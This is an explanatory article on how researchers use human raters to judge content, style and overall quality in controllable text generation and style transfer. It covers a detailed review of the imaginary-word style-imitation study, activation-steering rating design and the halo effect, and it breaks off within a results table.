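# Human evaluation of controllable text generation: rating content, style and overall quality, and the trade-off between topic and style

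## The task and the three questions put to raters

Controllable text generation is the task of producing text that meets stated conditions, most often a topic and a style. An ordinary language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and picks each according to its probability given the tokens before it. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, define the controlled version by adding a set of conditions, C, to that calculation:

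$$P(X \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, C)$$

Here X is the whole text, x_i is the token the model is currently generating, and x_{<i} is everything it has generated so far. The formula shows how the conditions enter the generation process, but not whether the finished text meets them. For style, researchers often ask people to judge this.

*Extensible Prompts for Language Models on Zero-shot Language Style Customization* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2022) includes the request "criticise the C++ language in Donald Trump's style". Trump's tweets rarely, if ever, discuss C++, a programming language, so a model has to apply his style to new material. The first three texts below are the openings of outputs printed in the paper, and the fourth is invented.

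| Result | Text |
|---|---|
| Right topic, right style | "C++ is a very difficult language to learn and understand." |
| Topic only | "The C++ language is a mess." |
| Style only | "The Radical Left Democrats, working closely with their beloved partner…" |
| Neither | "The museum opens at ten and closes at five." |

Ge and colleagues present the first text as a success, but a reader who saw the sentence without its label might not think of Trump. Because of judgements like this, raters answer separate questions about content fidelity (whether the text is about what the request asked for) and style strength (how clearly it shows the requested manner). In a third question, they give an overall score, which is their own single judgement of the whole text.

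### Content: relevance or kept meaning

In open-ended writing, raters can check the text only against the request, so they judge content by its relevance, which covers more than topic. The rating instructions in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) divide relevance into topic, genre and explicit instructions, so a short story about the right subject fails if the request was for an essay. Stance can matter too. Ge and colleagues also requested criticism of C++ in the style of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. The output was on topic but barely critical, as it began by calling C++ "a great language" before adding that it does not suit every job.

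Rewriting, which researchers usually call style transfer, starts from an existing text. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) defines the task as p(t′ | s, t), which means producing a new text t′ from a source text t and a desired style s. Content now means that t′ keeps the meaning of t. The survey's example turns "Please, let us know of your needs" into "What do you want?", which keeps the meaning loosely, but the survey requires the two contents to be similar only "for some definition of 'similar'".

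A source text gives raters something definite to compare the output with, but it also lets a system score well on content by changing nothing. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, tested a program that simply copied its input on a formality task. On automatic measures out of 100, it scored 80.1 for similarity of meaning, 88.4 for fluency and 5.2 for style. A high content score in rewriting therefore means little without the style score.

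### Fluency, and two meanings of "overall"

A text can be on topic, show the style and still be badly written. Liang and colleagues give the example of a request for gardening advice that gets the reply "Tomatoes need sun water good grow." Krishna and colleagues point out that rewritten text can score well on both style and meaning even when it is ungrammatical, so fluency needs to be measured separately. Only 10 of the 23 style-transfer papers they surveyed did this.

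It is less obvious what such a measure should capture. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019) argues for rating "naturalness", meaning whether a person could have written the text, rather than grammaticality. A grammatical sentence can be nonsense, like the linguist Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", and people often write ungrammatically. The choice matters for style control because a good imitation of a hasty text message should contain grammatical mistakes, which a rater marking grammar will penalise.

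"Overall" has two meanings in this literature. It may be a mark that a rater gives after reading the text, as in the human evaluations by Ge and colleagues. It may also be a score that researchers compute from separate marks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of steering language models, uses a model judge (a language model that rates texts in place of a person). The judge marks each text from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contains the requested concept, whether it relates to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, an average that one low mark reduces sharply.

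Human studies also calculate summary scores from separate ratings. In *HyperStyler* (2026), which concerns rewriting in a particular author's style, raters judged style and content, and the summary score is a geometric mean rather than a rating they gave. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) combines people's marks for concept, fluency and relevance by harmonic mean. Ge and colleagues use "overall" both for a rater's judgement in the human evaluations and for the two means in the automatic evaluation of rewriting. A composite of topic and style marks cannot show that a rater disliked a text with the right topic and style.

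### Ways of controlling style

The simplest method is to ask for the style in words, perhaps with a few examples. This works when the model has learned the style and words can describe it. Ge and colleagues point out that Shakespeare's name is enough to prompt for his style, but an ordinary person's way of writing is hard to put into a prompt. The user can adjust the strength of the style with words like "slightly" or "very", but can't set it numerically.

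Prompt tuning replaces the description with a few artificial input tokens placed in front of the request. Researchers train these tokens on examples of the style while keeping the model's own weights fixed. According to *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models* (2025), prefix-tuning, a version of this idea for GPT-2, updated only about 0.1% as many parameters as the model contains.

Fine-tuning trains the model further, or trains small matrices added to its layers, on text in the target style. Wang, Jojic and colleagues (2017), in *Steering Output Style and Topic in Neural Response Generation*, trained a conversation model on 46 million pairs of Twitter messages and then on 6,474 sentences from John F. Kennedy's speeches. They stopped when the model's predictions on held-out sentences began to worsen. More training strengthens the style, but the developer chooses the amount beforehand and cannot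 adjust it for a single request.

Guidance during decoding leaves the trained model alone and changes the probabilities of the next word as the text is being written. Wang and colleagues tried an early form. At each step, one model gives the probability of every possible next word as a reply to the conversation, p₁, and a second model, trained only on the target speaker, gives the probability of the same words in that speaker's language, p₂. The program multiplies the two as

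$$p_1^{\lambda_1} \, p_2^{\lambda_2}$$

and rescales the results so that they sum to one before it picks a word. A word needs reasonable support from both models to have much chance. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are numerical settings, and Wang and colleagues describe adjusting them by hand to trade style against the accuracy of the answer. Later systems such as PPLM, FUDGE and GeDi use small classifiers in place of the second language model.

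Activation steering works on the numbers inside the model. While the model processes a token, each layer holds a long list of values, its activations h. The method adds a vector v that represents the style or concept:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A common way to find v is to average the activations on texts that have the property, average them on texts that lack it, and subtract the second average from the first. Wu and colleagues call this difference-in-means. The number α is the steering strength.

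Decoding guidance and activation steering have a numerical strength setting, while instructions, prompt tuning and fine-tuning in their basic forms do not. Having this setting does not make a method better. In *AxBench*, prompting beat every other method and fine-tuning came second. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested control of personality, sentiment and language features. On the model Gemma-2-9B, plain instructions reached a composite score of 3.10 out of 4, against 2.56 for the best steering method, even though the researchers had first searched for a good steering strength. The gap may be closing. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, agree that steering often does worse than prompting, but report that a version of steering that varies the strength from token to token compares favourably with prompting on *AxBench*. A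 numerical setting is useful for studying trade-offs because an experimenter can raise it in small steps and watch what happens to the content.

### How the format took shape

Raters were asked separate questions about style and content before large language models existed. In *Paraphrasing for Style*, Xu, Ritter and colleagues (2012) built programs that turned modern English into Shakespeare's. Two of the researchers then rated 100 lines from *Romeo and Juliet* on how well each kept its meaning, how much its wording had changed, its style and its overall quality. The system rated best for meaning had changed its input little, a pattern that was common in later work.

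Wang and colleagues applied the separate questions to open-ended dialogue in 2017. Crowd workers saw replies to 64 conversation openers on politics, science and technology. They rated quality from 1 to 5 and ticked the replies that seemed to belong to a given persona and those related to a given topic. Workers matched 21% of the Kennedy model's replies to Kennedy, against 10% for a baseline without style control. They matched 33% to the intended topic, against 22% for the baseline. The model trained on song lyrics also beat the baseline on style (31% to 23%) and topic (17% to 9%), but its quality rating was lower, at 2.37 against 2.68. The quality scale measured relevance as well as writing, since a reply that made sense but had nothing to do with the conversation got a 2.

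For rewriting tasks, *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* named three aspects in 2019: style transfer intensity, content preservation and naturalness. It argued for all three by describing how a system can fail on one while doing well on the others. A system may change a review from negative to positive but also alter the place names. It may keep the content but repeat "the" over and over. Or it may copy its input almost exactly, which preserves the content and reads naturally but leaves the style unchanged. Ge and colleagues instead asked raters about content, style and overall quality, with no separate question on fluency. Although both sets have three questions, results from one do not translate directly into the other.

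By 2021 there was enough of this work to count. Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Human Evaluation for Style Transfer*, went through 97 papers and found that 69 had used human raters. People rated style in 52 of the papers, preservation of meaning in 54 and fluency in 51. The format was thus well established, but the descriptions of it were poor:

- In 45% of the evaluations it was unclear who the raters were or what background they had.
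- In 42% the paper did not specify how many ratings each text received.
- Only 20% of the papers reported inter-rater agreement, that is, how far different raters gave the same text the same rating.
- Four papers released the ratings themselves.

Papers also used different names for the same criterion, such as "content similarity" and "semantic adequacy", and raters may well answer those differently. Only 19% of papers based their evaluation of style on an earlier one. Most of the numbers in this literature are therefore safest to use for comparing systems within one paper.

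Researchers still use the format. *AuthorMix* (2026), on rewriting text in an author's style, had people rate meaning, fluency and style, and it does report rater agreement. But *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), on detecting machine-written Russian, still cites the 2021 review's complaint that protocols are underspecified.

### Where style and content come apart, and where they do not

Asking raters separate questions assumes that the qualities they rate are separate. How well that assumption holds depends on the style, as two examples from Briakou and colleagues show. "Gotta see both sides of the story" becomes formal as "You have to consider both sides of the story", which makes the same claim. But when "The screen is just the right size" is made negative, it becomes "The screen is too small", which makes the opposite claim. The second rewrite does what the task required, so a rater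 who judges literally whether the meaning survived has to fail a correct answer.

Krishna and colleagues avoid this problem by reserving "style transfer" for changes that preserve meaning. They call changes that alter meaning "attribute transfer" and leave sentiment out of their experiments. This makes it fair to ask raters whether an output keeps the content of its input. On a formality task, raters accepted fewer than 25% of the outputs of two leading systems as paraphrases of their inputs. Changing formality does not require losing that much meaning, so the low rate was due to the systems.

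Schoch, Du and Ji (2021), in *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets*, distinguish between a text's meaning and its details. Changing the sentiment alters the meaning but keeps most of the details, so the text may still mention a screen and its size. Rewriting an expert's text for lay readers can keep the meaning but lose details, because some technical content has no plain equivalent. The question "Did it keep the content?" can therefore have two answers for one text, so raters need to know whether the researcher is asking about meaning or details.

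Sentiment was the most studied case in style transfer. Briakou and colleagues counted 53 papers on it and 24 on formality. *Text Style Transfer* (2020), a survey of the field, explains that this happened because researchers took "style" to mean whatever labels their datasets carried, and collections of positive and negative text suited the available methods. The survey acknowledges that calling sentiment a style is debatable.

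One practical remedy is to hide the style from the rater. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* masks the words that mark sentiment and asks people to compare what remains, but acknowledges that dividing words into style and content is a simplification. Its example is "dog", which is content in "That is a man with a dog" and an insult in "That man is a dog". Some linguists reject the division altogether. Krishna and colleagues cite one of them, Penelope Eckert, who holds that style and meaning are inseparable, but they keep the division because uses such as disguising an author's identity or simplifying a text depend on it. That seems reasonable for formality, where a rater can usually tell style from meaning.

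A named person's style is harder to separate from the topic. The tweet about "Radical Left Democrats" sounds like Trump partly because of its phrasing and partly because of whom it attacks, so removing the subject would also remove some of the style.

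## A study in full: imitating three people's styles

Ge and colleagues released the first version of their study in 2022 and presented a fuller one in 2023 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They wanted a language model to write like a particular person about things that person had never discussed. They ran four methods on the same model and had people rate the results for content, style and overall quality, so readers can see where each method fails. Meta released the model, OPT-6.7B, in 2022. It has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions.

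### A made-up word for a person's style

Ge and colleagues' method adds one new word, which they call an imaginary word, to the model's vocabulary for each person. A language model represents every word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and in OPT-6.7B each list has 4,096 entries. Training adjusts only the new word's 4,096 numbers. A user can then put the word into an ordinary sentence that asks for a text on any subject in "the style of" that word.

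This is close to prompt tuning, and the difference lies in what surrounds the new token during training. In prompt tuning it stands alone in front of the person's text, while an imaginary word sits inside a sentence of normal English. Suppose a person u has written a tweet with the tokens x₁ to xₙ, and the words of the prompt are p₁ to pₘ. Training looks for the embedding w̃ᵤ that gives the highest value of

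$$F(\tilde{w}_u) = \log P(x_1 \dots x_n \mid p_1, \dots, \tilde{w}_u, \dots, p_m)$$

In other words, the new word should make the person's real tweets as probable as possible.

This objective does not distinguish between style and topic. If someone tweets about AI every day, a word that pushes the model towards AI will make those tweets more probable, just as a word that captures the person's phrasing will. The word may capture both, and the model will then bring up AI even when asked to write about something else.

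Ge and colleagues' remedy is context-augmented learning, which has two parts. The first is to train the word in several different sentence templates, so that it does not depend on one particular wording. With T templates, the objective becomes an average:

$$F(\tilde{w}_u) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_1 \dots x_n \mid p_1^{(t)}, \dots, \tilde{w}_u, \dots, p_{m_t}^{(t)})$$

The second part is to include a keyword in the prompt that indicates the tweet's content. If the prompt already mentions GPT-3, there is little benefit in the new word encoding that this person likes to write about GPT-3, so it can encode more about their style.

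The keywords come from OPT itself. Ge and colleagues show it a tweet followed by a request for the top keywords, which gives several candidates. They then place each candidate k in a second prompt, with words r₁ to rₗ, and keep the one that makes the tweet most probable:

$$k^* = \arg\max_{k} \, \log P(x_1 \dots x_n \mid r_1, \dots, k, \dots, r_l)$$

The first version of the paper checks whether this works as intended by measuring perplexity on unseen tweets from 20 of the most followed Twitter accounts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

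| | Without a keyword | With a keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no imaginary word | 39.2 | 36.6 |
| Imaginary word, trained without augmentation | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Imaginary word, trained with augmentation | 30.8 | 28.5 |

Without a keyword, the word trained the simple way predicts the tweets slightly better than the word trained with augmentation. Adding the keyword hardly helps the first word, but it improves the second by 2.3 points, enough to overtake the first. This is what one would expect if the first word already encoded the usual topics and the second did not. Predicting real tweets differs from writing new text on an unfamiliar subject, so Ge and colleagues used human raters to evaluate the latter.

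### What the raters scored

The three people were Donald Trump, Satya Nadella and Sheldon Cooper, a physicist in the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*. The training texts were tweets for Trump and Nadella and lines of dialogue for Cooper. The researchers then generated texts from 100 prompts not used in training. Some prompts asked for subjects well outside the person's usual range, such as C++, which neither Nadella's tweets nor Cooper's lines in the training data mention.

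Ge and colleagues pooled the outputs of all the methods and removed any sign of which method had produced which text. They split the pool into two groups and gave each group to two graduate students, so two people scored every text. The students judged only the first line of each output, because OPT tends to carry on writing past the point where a person would stop. They could give 0, 0.5 or 1 on each question:

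| Score | Content | Style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the prompt | Clearly the wrong style | Low quality: irrelevant or in the wrong style |
| 0.5 | Somewhat relevant | The rater is not sure whether the style fits | In between: the text does not look natural, or its style is not very distinct |
| 1 | Relevant | The appropriate style | Good quality: much like what the person would say in answer to the prompt |

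A middle score for content means the text was partly relevant, while a middle score for style means the rater was unsure. An average style score of 0.5 could therefore mean that half the texts were good imitations, or that the raters were unsure about every text.

The overall score is also narrower than its name suggests. A text scored 1 only if it was both relevant and in the right style, and failing on either meant a 0. A clear, well-written paragraph about C++ that sounded nothing like Trump therefore counted as "low quality". Fluency mattered only for the middle score, which was given to texts that did not look natural.

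### The ratings

| Method | Content | Style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Imaginary word, without context-augmented learning | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Imaginary word, with context-augmented learning | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

Plain instructions did best on content and worst on style, but the plain prompts printed in the paper never name the person to be imitated. OPT was asked for a text criticising C++, and raters then judged whether the result sounded like Trump. The style score of 0.33 is therefore roughly what OPT gets for its normal way of writing. It does not measure how well OPT would have imitated Trump's style if asked.

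Prompt tuning gives almost the reverse result, with a style score of 0.92 and a content score of 0.34. The model had learned to write like Trump but mostly ignored the prompt. The imaginary word trained without augmentation scored about the same, which suggests that putting the trained token in an English sentence does very little by itself. Given a prompt for a text expressing concern about cloning technology, it produced "I'm not a fan of the term 'woke'." A rater could reasonably give that full marks for style and none for content. With augmentation, the output for the same prompt included "We do not clone people. We do not clone animals."

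The last two rows give the cleanest comparison in the study because they use the same model and the same kind of token, and differ only in training. Context-augmented learning raised content by 0.31 and lowered style by 0.10, and the overall score rose from 0.35 to 0.54. Style probably fell because the person's favourite subjects no longer appeared in the text. The gain in content is much larger than the loss in style, so the method improves on both earlier versions of the trained token.

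It still scored 0.10 lower on content than plain instructions, and its overall score of 0.54 means that many texts did not satisfy the raters.

The first version of the paper contains a smaller test with one judge, 100 prompts and only Trump's style. The results were much the same. Plain instructions scored 0.78 for content and 0.37 for style, the word without augmentation scored 0.44 and 0.94, and the word with augmentation scored 0.71 and 0.81. This is some evidence that the pattern does not depend on which students did the rating, although the same team ran both tests.

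### A person the model did not know

OPT's training data must have included a great deal of text by and about Trump, so the imaginary word trained for him might only evoke a style the model had already learned. To test this, Ge and colleagues took 1,500 posts by Hu Xijin, a Chinese newspaper commentator, and had GPT-4 translate them into English while keeping as much of the style as possible. They also added a fifth condition, in which the plain instruction asks for "Hu Xijin's style."

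| Method | Content | Style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Plain instructions that name Hu Xijin | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Imaginary word, with context-augmented learning | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

Naming him did not improve the style, so the model evidently had not learned how he writes. The imaginary word reached 0.72, so it can teach the model a new style as well as point to one it has already learned. The style it taught was, strictly, that of GPT-4's translations, and the raters judged resemblance to those.

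The fall in content from 0.86 to 0.61 is more surprising, and it came with no gain in style. Ge and colleagues do not explain it, but an unfamiliar name in a prompt may distract a small model, for instance by leading it to write about the person. If so, the trade-off in the main table arises partly because the prompts become harder to follow. The imaginary word scored 0.22 lower on content than the plain instruction here, but slightly higher than the instruction that named Hu. The plain instruction is the fairer baseline for measuring how much content is lost by asking for any style at all, while the instruction that named Hu is fairer for comparing ways of asking for a style.

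### Rewriting and model size

Ge and colleagues also used the trained tokens to rewrite existing text in a more formal or more polite style. The tokens had been trained only on examples of the target style, not on rewriting. Human raters gave prompt tuning 0.27 for content, 0.82 for style and 0.23 overall, and gave the imaginary word 0.64, 0.80 and 0.60. The content gap is about as large as in open-ended writing, but this time the imaginary word scored only slightly lower on style. Politeness is less tied to particular subjects than Trump's tweets are, so keeping subjects out of the word may have removed less of the style.

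The automatic measures show what went wrong with the other methods. BLEU counts how many words and phrases an output shares with rewrites by people. On the formality task, unchanged text scored 50.2 on BLEU and 4.3 on style, as measured by a classifier. Plain instructions scored 50.8 and 20.0, and Ge and colleagues found that in most cases the model had copied its input. Prompt tuning scored 16.2 and 76.7. Its token had never appeared next to a rewriting instruction, and the model did not follow the instruction when the two were combined. The imaginary word scored 38.7 and 71.9.

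Finally, the researchers tried their method on OPT models with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The results suggest that it works better in larger models, perhaps because they are better at combining a new word with the rest of a prompt. Ge and colleagues say they cannot be certain the trend continues beyond 6.7 billion parameters.

### GPT-4 as a second judge of content

After submitting the paper, Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the content too. They showed it each prompt and text and asked for a 1 if the text followed the instruction and a 0 if not.

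| Method | Human raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Imaginary word, with context-augmented learning | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73, and Ge and colleagues conclude that the content ratings are reliable. That seems right for the large difference, because both judges found that prompt tuning loses the topic most of the time, and no reasonable way of scoring would reverse that finding.

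The student raters and GPT-4 disagreed about the smaller difference. From plain instructions to the imaginary word, the content score fell by 0.10 in the students' ratings and by 0.01 in GPT-4's. The students' ratings suggest that adding the style reduces content quality modestly, while GPT-4's suggest almost no reduction. GPT-4 scored the first two methods slightly lower than the students did, but it scored the third, which the study set out to test, higher.

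The different scales may explain some of this. The students could give 0.5 to a text that was somewhat relevant, but GPT-4 had to choose between 0 and 1. If adding a style mostly turns relevant texts into somewhat relevant ones, and GPT-4 gives those a 1, its scores will not show the loss. The questions also differed, because the students judged relevance and GPT-4 judged whether the text followed an instruction. A correlation of 0.73 does not rule out these explanations, because the wide gap between prompt tuning and the other methods is enough to produce a high correlation. The students' scale was better suited to detecting a partial loss, but a difference of 0.10 over 100 prompts is small enough for chance to matter.

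### Limits of the study

The study's main limitation is its model, OPT-6.7B, which was small even in 2022 and had not been trained to follow instructions. Its output could stray from the request for reasons that have little to do with style, as seems to have happened with Hu Xijin. The content scores describe this model's behavior, and a better model would probably start with higher scores and lose less when imitating a style.

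The study also had only four raters, and they agreed less about style than about content. They saw only the first line, so the ratings don't measure whether a longer text would have stayed on topic or kept the style.

The study also compares methods without varying the strength of any one of them, so each row of the main table is a single setting. Prompt tuning has more style and less content than the imaginary word, but the two were trained differently. The table is good evidence that a method can trade content for style, though it cannot show how this trade-off changes as the control gets stronger.

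### Asking a current model for a style

Newer language models stay on topic much better than OPT did. Alsadhan (2026), in *Decoding AI Authorship*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for tweets in Trump's style about set policy topics, without examples or further guidance. The tweets were coherent and suited their context, but a classifier could tell them from Trump's real tweets with 95% to 97% accuracy. In emotional tone, GPT-4o and Gemini differed from Trump in opposite directions. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means more positive, the median was 20 for Trump's own tweets, 76 for GPT-4o's and 3 for Gemini's. A classifier of this kind is a harsher test than a human rater because it can detect statistical regularities that no reader would notice, so a tweet that fails it may still strike people as a good imitation.

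Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, measured both content and style, and their results agree well with the human ratings of OPT's output. They had models write passages with specified content in the styles of 30 authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books. Prompted GPT-4 scored 99.88 out of 100 for content but 10.82 for style. A model fine-tuned on the authors' texts scored 59.63 for content and 44.34 for style. The paper's proposed method is designed to keep content out of what the model learns about style, much as the keywords did for Ge and colleagues, and it scored 68.16 for content and 55.08 for style. When the researchers first trained that model on the authors' original passages, content fell to 39.23, style stayed about the same at 54.10, and the model copied more from the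 training texts. All of these scores come from classifiers and model judges. Four of the six style classifiers were built with the paper's own method, although all six ranked the systems in the same order.

Newer models have not closed the gap in style. In the rewriting study *HyperStyler*, human raters scored prompted GPT-5.4 at 0.47 for style and the trained system at 0.61, while the two were almost level on content. The study's automatic scores help explain the difference in style. On Reddit posts, GPT-5.4 moved further from the original author's style than the trained system did (0.918 against 0.818), but it did not get as close to the target author's (0.117 against 0.152).

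Ordinary people are especially hard to imitate. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models available in January 2026 samples from 100 Amazon reviewers and asked for new reviews in the same style. Most of the models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus, fell short. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but a check for overlap showed that it had reused whole sentences from the samples. A rater who had not seen the samples and was asked only about style might have given it the highest score.

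The gap also looks larger to some readers than to others. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked models and professionally trained writers to imitate 50 well-known authors, then showed readers one unlabeled text of each kind. When the models worked from instructions and examples, readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human imitations on style. Their odds of choosing the AI text were 0.16 times their odds of choosing the human one. General readers had no clear preference, with a ratio of 1.06. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on an author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI text, with ratios of 8.16 for the trained readers and 16.65 for the general ones.

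## Asking raters to judge one quality at a time

A rater who enjoys a text tends to score it higher on every question. When that happens, the separate ratings for content and style reflect the same overall opinion, so they can't show whether a method gained style by losing content. Researchers try to prevent this through the design of the rating session.

Xenos and colleagues describe one such session in unusual detail. They had developed a new way to compute the vector for activation steering and wanted to know whether people would agree with their model judge about it. Twenty-three raters scored 296 texts from five sources: the new method, three older steering methods, and the same model without steering.

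The study steers concepts rather than styles. Its ten concepts include dog training, fishing, islands and other places, and negative criticism of works of art. Most of these are topics, so they compete directly with the request. Repeated mentions of islands leave less room for the instructions in a recipe, but a recipe can be written formally without losing any content. The study is a close analogue of style control, though the conflict it measures is probably sharper than it would be for formality. The rating procedure would work for style with little change.

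### Choosing and presenting the texts

The concepts come from *AxBench*. Xenos and colleagues left out concepts about code and mathematics to keep the texts readable. They also left out concepts about punctuation and function words such as "the", because a rater could not tell a text successfully steered towards commas, for example, from one that the steering had broken.

They paired each concept with six requests, and each of the five methods answered all 60. Four of the 300 answers were excluded because the model judge failed to score them. Using the same requests throughout matters because some are easier to answer than others. The unsteered answers provide a baseline for the model's relevance and fluency.

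Raters did not know which method had produced a text. They saw the texts in random order and never saw two answers to the same request, so they could not score one answer by comparing it with another. But this meant different people scored the competing answers, so a lenient rater could make one method look better on a particular request. Random assignment should even this out over 60 requests, but not for any single request, and 202 of the 296 texts had only one rater.

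The model stopped after 128 tokens, so some answers ended mid-sentence. Xenos and colleagues left these answers as they were so that people and the model judge would score identical text. They told raters not to mark a text down for seeming incomplete.

### Three screens with no way back

Each text took three screens, always in the same order, and raters could not return to an earlier one.

| Question | What the rater sees | 0 | 1 | 2 |
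|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | The text alone | Incomprehensible or repetitive | Noticeable errors or awkward phrasing | Almost perfect |
| Relevance | The text and the request | Unrelated to the request | Slightly or indirectly related | Clearly and directly related |
| Concept | The text and the concept | Absent | A passing mention or a forced word | Worked in throughout the text |

The order of the screens controls what the rater knows. The first screen shows neither the request nor the concept, so neither can affect the fluency mark. The second screen shows the request but not the concept, so a recipe full of islands can lose marks for relevance, and the rater has no reason to excuse the islands as deliberate. The model judge rates each quality in a separate call with much the same information, except that it does not see the request when it rates the concept, whereas people have just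 read it.

This design keeps later information from affecting earlier marks, but it doesn't prevent each judgement from influencing the next, as Xenos and colleagues say it does. The same person answers all three questions about a text within a couple of minutes, so an impression from the first screen can still affect the mark on the third. The concept screen asks raters to ignore the quality of the writing, but that takes some effort when the text is very badly written.

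### Screening the raters

Before the session began, each rater scored two texts for which the correct score was 0. One, scored for fluency, repeated the same sentence three times. The other, scored for a concept about product development, was an unsteered reply to a translation request. The researchers excluded anyone who failed either check, a rule they had set in advance.

The second check is more useful here because a rater who gives a decent text decent marks on everything would fail it. But both checks use extreme cases, so a rater who cannot tell a 1 from a 2 would still pass them, and neither text tests the relevance question.

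Who the raters are also affects how well they separate the questions. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of evaluation practice, describes a study of machine-written summaries in which crowd workers' marks for language followed their marks for overall quality much more closely than experts' marks did. In another study it cites, crowd workers were more likely to judge a text by its form than by its content. Untrained raters evaluating style control may therefore miss a loss of content if the writing is good.

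### What the ratings showed

More than one person rated 94 of the texts, so agreement between raters can be measured. The table shows how often raters chose exactly the same mark and gives Gwet's AC2, which corrects for agreement by chance. It also gives the correlation between people's marks and the model judge's.

| Question | Same mark | AC2 | Correlation with model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 71.1% | 0.780 | 0.194 |
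| Relevance | 67.4% | 0.796 | 0.548 |
| Concept | 54.8% | 0.508 | 0.548 |

Raters agreed least about the concept, the quality the method was meant to control. Ge and colleagues also found that raters agreed least about style. Judging whether a text answers a request is easier than judging how fully it expresses a concept or style.

In the fluency row, people agreed with each other but hardly at all with the model judge. This is because people gave 77% of the texts the maximum mark, and a correlation has little variation to measure when most marks are the same. The judge was stricter and gave 175 of the 296 texts a 1, and people's marks were 0.33 higher on average. Xenos and colleagues attribute this difference to people being more lenient. The wording of the instructions may also have contributed, because the human raters' instructions said not to penalise lists and headings, while the judge's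 did not mention formatting.

With so many texts at the maximum, the fluency ratings could show serious damage but not a slight decline from good to fairly good. Even so, the separate questions revealed losses in relevance and fluency that a single overall mark would have mixed with the gain on the concept. Compared with the unsteered answer to the same request, the new method's answer did at least as well on the concept 97% of the time, but worse on relevance 41% of the time and worse on fluency 33% of the time.

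### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when a rater's impression of one quality influences their ratings of other qualities. Kim (2020), in *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect*, traces the idea to ratings of writing style in a 1907 study of American authors, where ratings of separate literary qualities drifted towards a judgement of general merit.

Kim describes three explanations for why a rater's scores for different qualities may be linked. The rater may form a general impression and apply it to everything, let one striking quality affect the other scores, or be unable to tell two qualities apart, perhaps because the form describes them badly. All three could affect ratings of style control. For example, an uncanny imitation of Trump could raise the content score of a tweet that barely mentions C++, and a rater who thinks of Trump's subjects as part of his style can't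 clearly separate content from style.

A halo can hide some or all of the trade-off between topic and style. If strengthening the style weakens the content, the style mark should rise and the content mark should fall, but a halo pulls the two marks together. Researchers who find a trade-off despite a halo have probably understated it, and those who find none may have missed it.

The halo effect does less harm when the goal is only to rank texts from best to worst. Kim cites research in which the size of the halo had little relation to the accuracy of the ratings. Kim also notes that the effect can even make an overall ranking more reliable, because every question then measures the same general impression. But this does not help a researcher find out which quality suffered.

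Two ratings can correlate highly without a halo effect. Garbled text really is harder to connect to a request, so fluency and relevance should both fall when steering breaks the output. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate the two causes in the marking of student essays. Model judges gave each essay several sub-scores, and a statistical model removed the part that essay quality, judge severity and criterion difficulty could explain, leaving residuals. Among twelve judges marking Portuguese essays, the raw sub-scores correlated with one another at 0.48 to 0.79, and the residuals at 0.15 to 0.49.

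Even the corrected figure depends heavily on the calculation. Sunkavalli found a halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when analysing trained human raters alone, and 0.36 to 0.59 for the same raters when the analysis included the model judges. The judges seemed to have more halo than people only in the first analysis, and Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved. Comparing two rating forms within one experiment is safer than comparing halo figures from different studies.

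### One task or several

The obvious remedy is to ask about each quality in a separate task. *RankME* (Novikova et al., 2018) tested this on 300 short texts that three systems generated from structured lists of facts. Crowd workers judged naturalness (whether a native speaker could have written the text), informativeness (whether it included all the useful facts) and overall quality. In one version, they answered all three questions at once, with the facts in view. In the other, each question was a separate task, and workers judging naturalness did not see the facts.

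The table shows the correlations between the ratings for two of the study's methods, an ordinary six-point scale and RankME. In RankME, workers score several texts relative to each other and to a reference text.

| Qualities compared | Six-point scale, together | Six-point scale, separate | RankME, together | RankME, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and overall quality | 0.54 | −0.01 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
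| Informativeness and overall quality | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.09 | −0.08 |

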